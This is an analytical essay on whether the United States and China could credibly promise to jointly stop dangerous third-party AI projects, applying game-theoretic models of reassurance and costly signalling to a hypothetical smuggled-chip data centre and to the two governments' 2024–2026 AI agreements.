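# Costly signals and reassurance between the United States and China over policing third-party AI projects

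## Why each rival would doubt the other's promise to police third parties

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers, and their governments have held occasional talks about the technology's dangers since 2024. Some of those dangers could come from a *third party* in either country or elsewhere, such as another state, a private firm, an armed group or a developer who publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it run) for anyone to download. A third party could build a system that both governments think too dangerous to exist. Washington and Beijing could agree to stop it together, but each would then rely on the other to do its share, even against the other's own friends and companies. For decades, scholars of international relations have studied why rivals doubt each other's promises and how they come to believe them, mostly with arms races and the Cold War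 in mind, and their theory applies here too.

### The port project

In a hypothetical case, a start-up rents a warehouse in a Southeast Asian port city and fills it with 30,000 advanced American-designed AI chips. US export rules forbid the sale, so shell companies buy the chips elsewhere and ship them in under false papers. No government has licensed the start-up to train a powerful model. About a third of its engineers are on loan from a large Chinese AI company, which expects a copy of the finished model in return. The host state is a security partner of the United States and earns well from selling the project electricity. Washington and Beijing have both declared that nobody should build a model that can attack power grids without human help, and this one, which finishes training in four months, will probably be able to.

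Under *joint enforcement*, the United States and China both act to stop AI projects that they have agreed are too dangerous. An *interdiction* is the act of stopping a project by seizing its chips, cutting off its computing power, closing its data centre or arresting the people who run it.

For the port project, Beijing would have to order the Chinese company to bring its engineers home and hand over its payroll and travel records, and perhaps prosecute managers at a firm it regards as a national asset. Washington would have to press a partner government to cut the electricity and let the police in. It would also have to pursue any American distributors who knowingly ignored the smuggling, and share some US intelligence on the smuggling routes with Beijing. Sharing that intelligence would be awkward because the same routes may carry chips into China.

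Whether a government would keep its promise to police third parties depends on preferences that its rival cannot see. Game theorists call these hidden preferences the government's *type*. A *sincere partner* prefers enforcing together to letting the other government enforce alone. An insincere partner prefers that its rival enforce alone, because the rival then shuts down projects that the rival's own friends profit from, while the insincere government's friends carry on with theirs.

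Sincerity in this sense depends little on goodwill. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a paper from a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that Beijing might cooperate on AI safety to keep the Communist Party in power, since a rogue system that spread chaos across China could threaten its rule. A government with that motive could sincerely help stop the port project while remaining a rival in everything else.

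### Promising effort against somebody else

A promise to police third parties is harder to verify than a promise by both governments not to train models above a certain size on their own soil. A government that broke the second promise would be doing or allowing the training at home, and large data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a great deal of power. A promise to enforce is a promise to make an effort against somebody else, and effort is much harder to observe from outside. If Beijing telephones the chairman of the Chinese company, Washington does not hear the call and cannot tell a stern order from a friendly warning to move the chips. Beijing cannot tell whether the American ambassador threatened the host government or merely raised the matter.

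The United States and China have long had this problem with fentanyl. Washington has accused Beijing of doing too little against the Chinese suppliers whose chemicals end up in the drug. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, telling reporters in September 2026 that China had "made every effort" to help, but outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

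The third party may also be a friend of the government that promised to police it, and each government already suspects the other of going easy on its own AI developers. Before the AI talks planned for September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took for Beijing's conditions. It demanded that Washington first prove its rules "equally effective against its own companies", according to the Center for American Progress paper. The paper also quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who ruled out a pause in AI development that same month because "the Chinese won't pause". Both remarks concern restraint at home, but enforcement abroad gives more grounds for the same suspicion, because a government can shield a friend just by acting slowly.

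A government that fails to stop a project can also claim that it was unable to, and this excuse is believable because it is often true. The port project might survive because Beijing protected it, because the company ignored a genuine order, or because the local police arrived a day late. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsements achieve little without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI risks and governments hold the power to act. Xiao, who is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that both governments still have to build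 much of the capacity they need.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much this excuse protects an insincere government. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is sincere. A sincere Beijing would fail to stop projects like this one 40% of the time, and an insincere Beijing would let them continue 90% of the time. If the port project survives, Washington's trust should fall to (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 31%. Now suppose that a sincere government would break its promise of self-restraint by accident 2% of the time, and an insincere one would break it 50% of the time. A single breach would reduce trust from 50% to about 4%. An insincere government therefore loses far less trust by shirking on enforcement than by cheating on restraint, and presumably knows it. A sincere government may try hard to enforce the promise and fail, with no good way to show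 that it tried.

### Talk, signals and reassurance

In the port case, each government would declare its good faith just as readily if it were insincere, since the declaration requires no sacrifice and might induce the other to act first. The other government would therefore learn little from hearing it, though it may well be true. Theorists call such a statement *cheap talk*.

A *costly signal* is an act by which an insincere government would lose more than a sincere one. That difference makes the act evidence of sincerity, and a large sacrifice or a rare gesture is not enough on its own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the airport when he landed in Shenzhen in November 2026, which Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. A Beijing that meant to exploit an AI agreement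 could have made this gesture about as easily as one that meant to honour it. Publicly arresting the Chinese company's managers before Washington had done anything would be better evidence, because an insincere Beijing would lose the model it hoped to receive, whereas a sincere one wanted the project ended anyway.

Signals of this kind serve *reassurance*, which means a government persuading its rival that its intentions are not hostile and that it will not take advantage if the rival lowers its guard. To deter, a government must instead convince its rival that it will fight, or at least punish, if the rival crosses a line, and the usual doubt is whether it is willing to. An act that helps with one can damage the other. If Washington threatened to sanction every Chinese AI company unless Beijing shut the port project, it would show resolve, but it might also persuade a sincere Beijing that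 the whole agreement was a pretext for crippling its industry.

The United States already polices AI computing in third countries to keep it away from China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) described the same move as a limit on what several other countries may provide to Chinese companies. If the United States proposed closing unlicensed data centres in Southeast Asia, a Chinese official would have an obvious reason to wonder whether it meant to target those that serve Chinese customers.

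Shared fear seems able to replace trust in talks between the two governments, but it works less well for the port project. The Center for American Progress paper says mutual trust "is not a prerequisite for serious talks" about slowing frontier AI, so long as both sides grasp how bad a loss of control would be. A government that misjudges its partner in talks has lost little. But if Washington shares what it knows about smuggling routes and Beijing uses the information to buy more chips, Washington ends up worse off than if it had kept quiet, however much both governments fear the model.

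### What the two governments have agreed, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI on 14 May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, likens them to setting up the table and finds no substantive agreement in the public record. Three months after the talks, the Chinese account of a meeting between Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, pointed to a second round, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted at the time. That round did not take place, and in September 2026 Xiao wrote that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official conversation on AI.

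The most specific commitment of the period came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies AI risk, cites the agreement as part of its evidence on China's attitude. But each government promised to restrain only itself and made no commitment about anyone else's arsenal.

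Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, though details were few (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defends talking to China as a way to see its successes and failures, and also mentions learning how to exploit its vulnerabilities. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that Washington might want the talks even if it didn't want them to succeed.

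Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first mechanisms, a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost clause for clause but name the technology differently. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House called it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's bulletin of 26 September, *Urgent* (2026). The difference is trivial in itself, but it means that one government publicly reported an agreement which the other's own announcement did not follow a day later.

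The larger gap was that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The port project might not count as such an incident because it has so far attacked no one.

Wang Yi's briefing after the visit comes closest to a promise about third parties. He said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online, but did not say whose misuse or what prevention would involve. The White House passages on AI that Stan and ChinaTechNews quote have no equivalent sentence, though in late August Bessent had previewed an agenda that reportedly included keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the Center for American Progress. Xiao likewise picks misuse by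 terrorists, criminal networks and other non-state groups as the most promising first subject for cooperation. That is probably the easier part of the problem, since neither government is friendly with terrorists. The port project is much harder because it includes a Chinese company and has an American partner as its landlord.

The two governments also disagree about whether their talks should lead to rules for everyone else. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, responded to the September deal by insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. A month later Wang called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

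They brought that disagreement to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump spoke at the leaders' plenary, a separate session from his meeting with Xi. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), citing White House pool reports, says he told the plenary that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control or stifle AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) instead reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Anadolu's wording would leave more room for a deal between two governments than IANS's, which sounds hostile to strong rules of any origin.

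Accounts of the meeting barely overlap. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not mention weapons. Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC the next day that the leaders had reached a narrower, military agreement. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, he described it inconsistently, both as human involvement in "any military decisions" and as a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump also spoke of agreed guardrails but gave no details. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) calls them "joint", while BigGo Finance's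 *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum".

As of 5 December 2026, none of these published accounts contains a commitment by either government to act against a third party's AI project. The two countries' cooperation against drugs and online fraud offers a model, since it targets private wrongdoers. Xi praised that cooperation in the same Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua reported, but on AI he asked only for communication and coordination. If the port project were real, either government could raise it through the new channel, but nothing they have announced would oblige the other to act. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

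## How a cooperative act can reveal a rival's intentions

A government that cannot bind its rival can still try to learn what the rival wants by watching how it behaves in a small case before relying on it in a large one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this idea formally in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), arguing that the many scholars who blamed mistrust for preventing cooperation often neglected what states can do about it. His main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the model to the reassurance strategies of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and returned to it in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, later turned the model into a game to test on students, with small cash prizes that keep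 the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

### Sincere and insincere players

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. A sincere player has the preferences of the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can run off and catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare, provided the other stays. An insincere player has the preferences of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In the second and final round of Yoder and Haynes's game, the prizes in dollars are as follows.

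| | Both cooperate | Player defects, other cooperates | Both defect | Player cooperates, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere player | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Insincere player | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The two rows differ only in the columns where the other player cooperates. Kydd assumes that both types value their security and lose equally if a partner exploits them, but that only the insincere type gains by exploiting others.

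It is debatable whether governments have stag-hunt preferences about AI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that they should, at least about building superintelligence themselves, because a race to build it would threaten the racing states with great-power conflict, loss of control over the system and a dangerous concentration of power. On this argument, an informed and rational state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it believed that others would. Even if that is right, neither Washington nor Beijing can see whether the other understands its own interests this way.

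Let t be the probability that each player assigns to the other being sincere, which is Kydd's definition of trust. In a one-round game, an insincere player would always defect. If other sincere players cooperate, a sincere player can expect t × 1 from cooperating and t × 2/3 + (1 − t) × 1/3 from defecting, so cooperation pays better only when t is above one half. Two sincere players with t at one third will therefore both defect and get 33 cents each, although they could have had a dollar each by cooperating. This is a small version of the *security dilemma*, in which states with no real quarrel compete because neither can be sure of the other's intentions.

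### What a smaller first round adds

Kydd's solution is to have the players repeat the game. The first round has the same structure as the second, but its payoffs are α times as large, where α is the *stakes*. The first round matters half as much as the second if α is 0.5, and twice as much if α is 2. After the first round, each player sees what the other did, revises its trust and chooses again. An insincere player now has a reason to cooperate in the first round, because doing so may fool its partner into cooperating in the second, when the insincere player can defect and take the full dollar.

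Yoder and Haynes describe four outcomes, which depend on trust and on the early stakes. When trust is fairly high and the early stakes are fairly low, both sincere and insincere players cooperate in the first round. A sincere player learns nothing from this *pooling* but trusts its partner enough to cooperate again, and an insincere partner then takes advantage. When trust is low and the early stakes are high, both types defect in both rounds, because a sincere player won't risk so much on a partner that will probably cheat.

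When trust and stakes are both low, the insincere player *mixes*, meaning it cooperates in the first round only some of the time. If it always faked sincerity this way, early cooperation would prove nothing, trust would stay too low for anyone to cooperate in the second round, and it would gain nothing by faking. If it never faked, sincere players would believe every cooperative act, and it could gain a lot by faking. Sincere players respond to this mixing by cooperating in the second round only some of the time.

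In the *separating* outcome, the one that matters for reassurance, sincere players cooperate in the first round and insincere ones defect, so each side learns whether the other is sincere. Two sincere players can then cooperate in the second round, no matter how little they trusted each other at the start.

Suitable stakes do not guarantee this. Whatever the stakes and the level of trust, both players may defect in both rounds simply because each expects the other to. Kydd excludes this possibility from his analysis, as do Yoder and Haynes, on the grounds that sincere players with enough trust would be unlikely to settle on defection when a better outcome was available. Governments that have long expected the worst of each other may do so anyway.

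### The stakes at which the types separate

Suppose both players expect sincere players to cooperate in the first round and insincere ones to defect. This separation holds only if neither type would gain by switching to the other's move. The prizes in the table determine the range of α in which it can hold.

An insincere player that fakes cooperation gets 2/3 instead of 1 if its partner cooperates, and 0 instead of 1/3 if its partner defects. Faking therefore lowers its payoff by 1/3 in either case, or by α/3 when scaled by the stakes, α. With probability t, however, its partner is sincere, believes the act and cooperates in the second round. The insincere player then gets 1 instead of the 1/3 it would have got if exposed, so its expected second-round gain is 2t/3. It refuses to fake when α/3 ≥ 2t/3, or α ≥ 2t.

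Now take the sincere player. With probability t its partner is also sincere, and cooperating early earns 1 instead of 2/3, a gain of α/3. With probability 1 − t its partner is insincere, and cooperating early earns 0 instead of 1/3, a loss of α/3. On average, cooperating early costs it (1 − t) × α/3 − t × α/3, which is α(1 − 2t)/3. Its reward in the second round is the same as the faker's, because with probability t it gets 1 instead of 1/3. It therefore cooperates when α(1 − 2t)/3 is no more than 2t/3, which gives an upper limit on the stakes. Putting the two conditions together, for t below one half, the types separate when

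2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

For example, if t is one third and α is 1, a sincere player pays an expected 11 cents in the first round to gain an expected 22 cents in the second. An insincere player would have to pay 33 cents for the same 22, so it declines. When t is one half or more, early cooperation costs a sincere player nothing on average, and the upper limit disappears.

| Trust (t) | Lowest stakes that separate | Highest stakes that separate | Stakes at which Yoder and Haynes predict separating |
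|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 | not tested |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 | not tested |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.8 and 1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | no limit | 1 and 2 |
| 67% | 1.33 | no limit | 2 |

Yoder and Haynes published predictions for 18 combinations of three levels of trust and six stakes (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 2). The formula matches 16 of them and is consistent with the other two, which fall exactly on a boundary between outcomes. With trust at one third and stakes of 2, a sincere player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Yoder and Haynes list the case as one where everybody defects. With trust at one half and stakes of 1, an insincere player is indifferent, and they list the case as separating.

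The range shrinks quickly as trust falls. Its upper end is 1/(1 − 2t) times its lower end, a ratio of 3 when trust is one third but only 1.25 when trust is 10%. This is because, as the payoff table shows, the two types want different things only if their partner cooperates. When the partner is unlikely to cooperate, they face nearly the same gamble and behave in nearly the same way. A sincere player is always somewhat more willing to take the risk, which is the condition in Kydd's central result, but the difference is small when trust is low.

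### Too risky to send or too cheap to believe

*Offensive realists* think that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must therefore act as if the worst were true. They deny that signals of the right size exist in practice. A peaceful state that feels insecure will not make a gesture large enough to reveal its intentions, because doing so would expose it to attack. When exploitation is difficult and gestures are safe, hostile states will make them too, to lull the other side. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem".

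Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, applied the objection to weapons. When defence is stronger than attack, a peaceful state can make concessions safely, but every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little. Only a large concession would show good intentions. In Montgomery's account, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

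Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, applied the pessimistic view to the United States and China in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He argued that great powers rarely disarm in any meaningful way, because doing so may leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. He also argued that joining international institutions proves little, since powerful states can break the rules they helped write. Kydd was one of four scholars who replied to Rosato's longer article on the subject, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Correspondence*. Rosato still takes the pessimistic view in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), which finds that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

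Kydd's answer to the Goldilocks problem is the range derived above. As long as trust is above zero, however low, 2t/(1 − 2t) is larger than 2t, so some stakes always exist that a sincere player will risk and an insincere one will not. Security seekers can therefore cooperate if they start with something small enough, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", as Kydd wrote in his 2005 book, which Yoder and Haynes quote.

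Kydd's conclusion is mathematically correct, and it refutes the claim that rational states can never learn anything from each other's behaviour, but it is hard to apply. A government that saw a 1% chance that its rival was sincere would have to find a first step between 2% and 2.04% as important as the later decision. If it saw a 10% chance, the range would be 20% to 25%. Nobody can measure the importance of closing a data centre that precisely, and the two governments would have to agree on the measurement. Low trust also hindered cooperation in the laboratory much more than Kydd's conclusion would suggest.

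Under the same formula, cooperation is harder to start if the first round's stakes are fixed. Kydd lets the stakes adjust to the existing level of trust. With fixed stakes, sincere players will cooperate only when t is at least α/(2 + 2α), which is 25% if both rounds are equally important. A 2026 variant of the model with fixed first-round stakes has a similar minimum, below which cooperation doesn't start. If Washington trusts Beijing too little to make the first move, a sincere Beijing that knows this will hold back too, even if it thinks well of Washington, because it expects Washington to hold back.

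Fixed stakes are probably the more realistic assumption for joint enforcement. Two governments negotiating an arms treaty can choose to start with ten missiles or a hundred, but they can't set the size of a case like the port project and can only choose among the cases that arise. Steps a government takes at home may make reassurance possible below the floor, because their payoff depends less on how the rival responds.

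Kydd also argued in the 2005 book that, since suitable signals should always be available, the natural reading of a failed attempt at reassurance is that at least one side was not a security seeker. That inference is unsafe when trust is low, because the range of suitable signals is then narrow. Two sincere governments that start at 10% trust could easily pick a first step worth 30% of the later decision and both refuse to take it. If each then followed Kydd's reading, both would mistake a poor choice of case for evidence of bad faith.

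One of Rosato's arguments still holds after these calculations, which is that intentions can change. Kydd's players keep the same type in both rounds, but a real government may get a new leader, or its leader may have a change of mind, and its earlier behavior would then no longer show its current intentions. Change can also encourage cooperation. *Endogenous Preferences, Credible Signaling, and the Security Dilemma* models a state whose preferences shift in response to how the other side treats it. A sincere player then has another reason to start cooperating, and sometimes to continue after a rebuff, because doing so might make its partner sincere too. The paper still finds that two benign states can end up in conflict.

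### How an insincere partner could exploit joint enforcement

Kydd wrote about states that might attack or outbuild each other. Extending his model to the policing of third parties relies on inference rather than tested theory, but the basic structure fits. In the port project, each government can do something the other cannot, and a government that wanted the project stopped would have good reason to prefer acting together. The worst outcome for either is to act against its own friends while the other's friends carry on, which is the 0 in the payoff table.

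The comparison between joint enforcement and an arms race fails on what an insincere partner wants. In an arms race, that partner wants to get ahead, so almost any real restraint will hurt it. But a government could exploit joint enforcement in at least four ways, and a move that one such government would hate might suit another.

A *shielder* protects its clients, meaning the companies, allies and favoured groups whose projects it expects to benefit from, but it will help to stop anyone else. If China were a shielder, it might vigorously police a Russian or Brazilian start-up while letting its own company finish the model in the port.

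A *selective enforcer* uses the agreement to target the other government's friends. Its raids, seizures and long lists of sanctioned firms can look impressive at first glance, but the lists include none of its own firms.

A *free-rider* wants dangerous projects stopped but would like the other government to bear the burden. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a free-rider is hard to tell from a hostile state, since both decline to contribute. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not tell whether the United States, a protectionist rising power, also wanted an open world economy. Yoder thinks American officials have had similar trouble interpreting China's reluctance to contribute to global public goods.

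Free-riders do not quite match either row of Kydd's table. Both of his types would rather see nobody act than act alone, whereas a free-rider that truly feared the model in the port would act alone if the other government refused to act for long enough. The remedy also differs, because an offer to split the cost might win over a free-rider but would not sway a shielder.

A *collector* joins to learn things, such as what its partner knows about smuggling routes and how the partner found out, and it cooperates well for as long as it keeps receiving information. Yoder mentions the same risk in arms control, where the openness needed to enforce a treaty also exposes each side's weak points. Chu's remark about exploiting China's vulnerabilities would give Beijing some grounds to suspect Washington of joining for this reason.

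| Insincere partner | What it would gladly do | What it would refuse to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shielder | Stop projects with which it has no ties | Close down or prosecute a client |
| Selective enforcer | Act against the other side's friends | Apply the same rule to its own |
| Free-rider | Endorse, attend, advise | Pay a large share of the cost |
| Collector | Join investigations and ask for evidence | Hand over its own evidence first |

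A government may of course be more than one of these, or be a shielder towards one company and perfectly sincere about the rest.

### Which partners would refuse to copy the move

In Kydd's model, every insincere player loses α/3 by faking. In enforcement, the loss depends on the move and the kind of partner, so it has to be worked out separately for each case. A move is evidence that a partner is not a shielder only if a shielder would lose more by copying it than it would gain from the added trust. The same comparison is needed for the other three kinds of partner.

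Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is sincere and a 15% chance that it is each of the four kinds of insincere partner. Beijing helps to break up a terrorist group's small AI project. Every kind of partner would do that, since it takes little effort and no state backs the group, so Washington's trust should stay at 40%. Next, Beijing prosecutes the managers of the Chinese company behind the port project, seriously harming a firm it had supported. A shielder, a selective enforcer and a free-rider would all have refused, but a collector might have gone ahead if it valued American intelligence more than the company. Trust should rise to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. If Beijing then gave Washington useful evidence about the smuggling network before receiving any, which a collector would also refuse to do, Washington would have little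 reason left to doubt its sincerity.

Xiao proposes that the two governments begin with cases like the terrorist one. These may well be the right cases for practising cooperation, and acting on them would stop some dangerous people. But neither government has friends involved in such cases, so their agreement reveals little about what either would do if a friend were involved.

A sacrifice that hurts sincere and insincere partners equally does not help tell them apart. Suppose cooperating in the first round costs both types an extra 10 cents, perhaps because a prosecution angers an industry that any government would need. With trust at one third, the range of stakes that separates the types falls from 0.67–2 to about 0.37–1.1. A sincere player expects to gain only 22 cents in the second round, so if the shared cost rose above that, it would not cooperate at any stakes. Yoder similarly argues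 that most of the reassurance signals scholars have proposed, such as cutting forces or forgoing easy expansion, also burden honest states. Honest states therefore send weaker signals, which are easier to fake.

A less hostile partner may be more likely to fake cooperation than the most hostile one. According to Yoder, in models of reassurance the greediest states consistently reveal their intentions early, because they value what they can take immediately more than what they might gain by waiting. A Chinese leadership that wanted the model in the port above everything else would probably just protect the project. A leadership that wanted the model only a little, and also wanted American intelligence, would have more reason to fake enforcement convincingly.

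### Whether the move concerns third parties

Kydd suggested that two states could sign a trade treaty first and a security treaty second, so that cooperating on trade would build trust on security, the more important matter. Yoder objects that this treats good intentions as a general trait, when a state may cooperate willingly on one issue and be hostile on another. Observers often cannot tell which issue an act is about. China might want the islands of the South China Sea for natural resources, national identity, military position or control over shipping, and the first two motives would worry Washington much less than the others. A government with something to hide will offer the more harmless explanation, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s when it claimed to be reuniting ethnic Germans.

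For an AI agreement, what matters is how a government will treat a third party's project. The nuclear commitment that Biden and Xi made in 2024 is almost no evidence of whether either government would prosecute a favoured company. A government could be entirely honest about its own training runs and still shield a third party's project from enforcement.

A government may also act against a third party for reasons unrelated to cooperation with its rival. If Beijing arrested the company's managers for tax fraud or for bribing officials, Washington could not be sure that the port project had anything to do with the arrests. China's leaders might have wanted the managers removed for other reasons and seen American gratitude as an added benefit. Charges that named the project and the conduct would be better evidence, especially if Beijing used them again in the next case.

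### Whether the other side can see the move

The players in Kydd's model always see what their partner did in the first round, but a government watching its partner's enforcement mostly sees only whether the project stopped. With the failure rates assumed earlier for the port case, 40% for a sincere government and 90% for an insincere one, a success is much more informative than a failure. If the project closes, trust should rise from 50% to (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 86%. A sincere government that wants to show its sincerity should therefore favour cases that it can probably win and that an insincere one would not pursue, because even determined attempts will do little to build trust if they fail.

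The government that acts must also know what its partner saw. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's (2025) analysis, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, public misperceptions allow cooperation to emerge eventually, while private ones lead to conflict traps. Suppose Beijing orders the company out of the port, but American intelligence wrongly reports that the engineers are still at work. If Washington complains openly, Beijing can produce the travel records. If Washington stops sharing intelligence without saying why, Beijing will think Washington has broken its word for no reason, and may do the same.

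### Whether the move can be undone

An insincere partner loses little by copying a reversible move, because it can cooperate until the other side has committed itself, then reverse course and recover most of what it gave up. Beijing could call the engineers home and send them back a month later, and the host government could restore the power supply in an afternoon. Scrapping the chips or publishing the company's payroll would be much harder to reverse. Moves like these also partly address Rosato's point about changing intentions, because their effect lasts even if the government that made them changes its mind or loses office.

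But permanence also makes a move riskier for a sincere government, which brings the move closer to the upper limit on stakes. If Washington persuades the host state to scrap 30,000 chips and Beijing then shields the next project, Washington has angered a partner, gained nothing in return, and cannot take back what it gave. Because the two governments trust each other so little, a sincere one may reasonably refuse any move it cannot reverse.

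Other moves fall between these two, because a government can reverse them only after a delay. If the host state locked the port project's chips in a guarded warehouse for a year, it could still return them if the agreement collapsed. Beijing would lose a year's use of the model, a long time in AI, if it had been counting on it, but would lose nothing if it wanted the project stopped.

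## Four kinds of costly signal, and how a shift in power weakens them

What Washington learns from a costly signal by Beijing depends on when Beijing bears the cost and whether it can avoid the cost by keeping its promise. Most later work relies on the distinction in Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, between sinking costs and tying hands. A government *sinks costs* when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, whatever it does later. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, usually by promising so publicly that voters or foreign governments will punish it for backing down. Political scientists call this punishment *audience costs*, which a government avoids by keeping its promise.

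Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two properties allow four combinations, of which scholars had studied only two. Quek added *installment costs*, which the sender incurs later whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which the sender incurs now and recovers, wholly or partly, if it keeps its promise. In the port project, the four might look like this.

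| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on whether the sender keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk cost: Washington compensates the host state in advance for the electricity sales it will lose by turning away unlicensed data centres | Reducible cost: Beijing places AI chips abroad as a deposit and forfeits them if it shields a project |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost: both governments commit themselves to funding a permanently staffed joint monitoring office | Tied-hands cost: Xi publicly promises that no Chinese company will accept a model from an unlicensed project, and loses face if one does |

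Quek's example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but running it costs money every year (Quek roughly estimates $260 million for a NATO base) and brings a lasting risk of accident or misuse. A joint monitoring office would also have installment costs. Opening it would cost little, but the payroll would continue for decades, and so would the risk that the other government's staff learned more than their hosts intended.

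Either government could stop paying its installments, though. Quek separates installments that a sender cannot escape, such as the upkeep of something too expensive to dismantle, from those it could cancel, which may need further commitment to back them. A rival will discount a promised installment because the sender could cancel it, and also because it lies in the future.

Bomb shelters are Quek's example of a reducible cost. A government pays for them up front but recovers part of the expense if it goes to war, because it loses fewer people. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received the report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. Preparing hospitals made the American threat to fight more believable because it reduced the losses the United States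 would suffer in a war, though it did not make an American victory more likely. In Quek's experiments, only reducible costs improved credibility even when they were small.

Reassurance needs a cost that the sender recovers by keeping the peace, and there are fewer historical examples of this than of costs recovered by fighting. Yoder notes that Altman and Quek, in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024), found reducible costs to be far more common than pure sunk costs. But that finding concerns threats. A government that buys weapons to impress an enemy can also use them if war comes, while one that disarms to reassure an enemy gets no similar benefit and may end up less safe.

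Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. A government that mobilises its army spends money it cannot recover, improves its chances in a war and publicly stakes its reputation. Fearon conceded that pure examples of sunk costs are rare.

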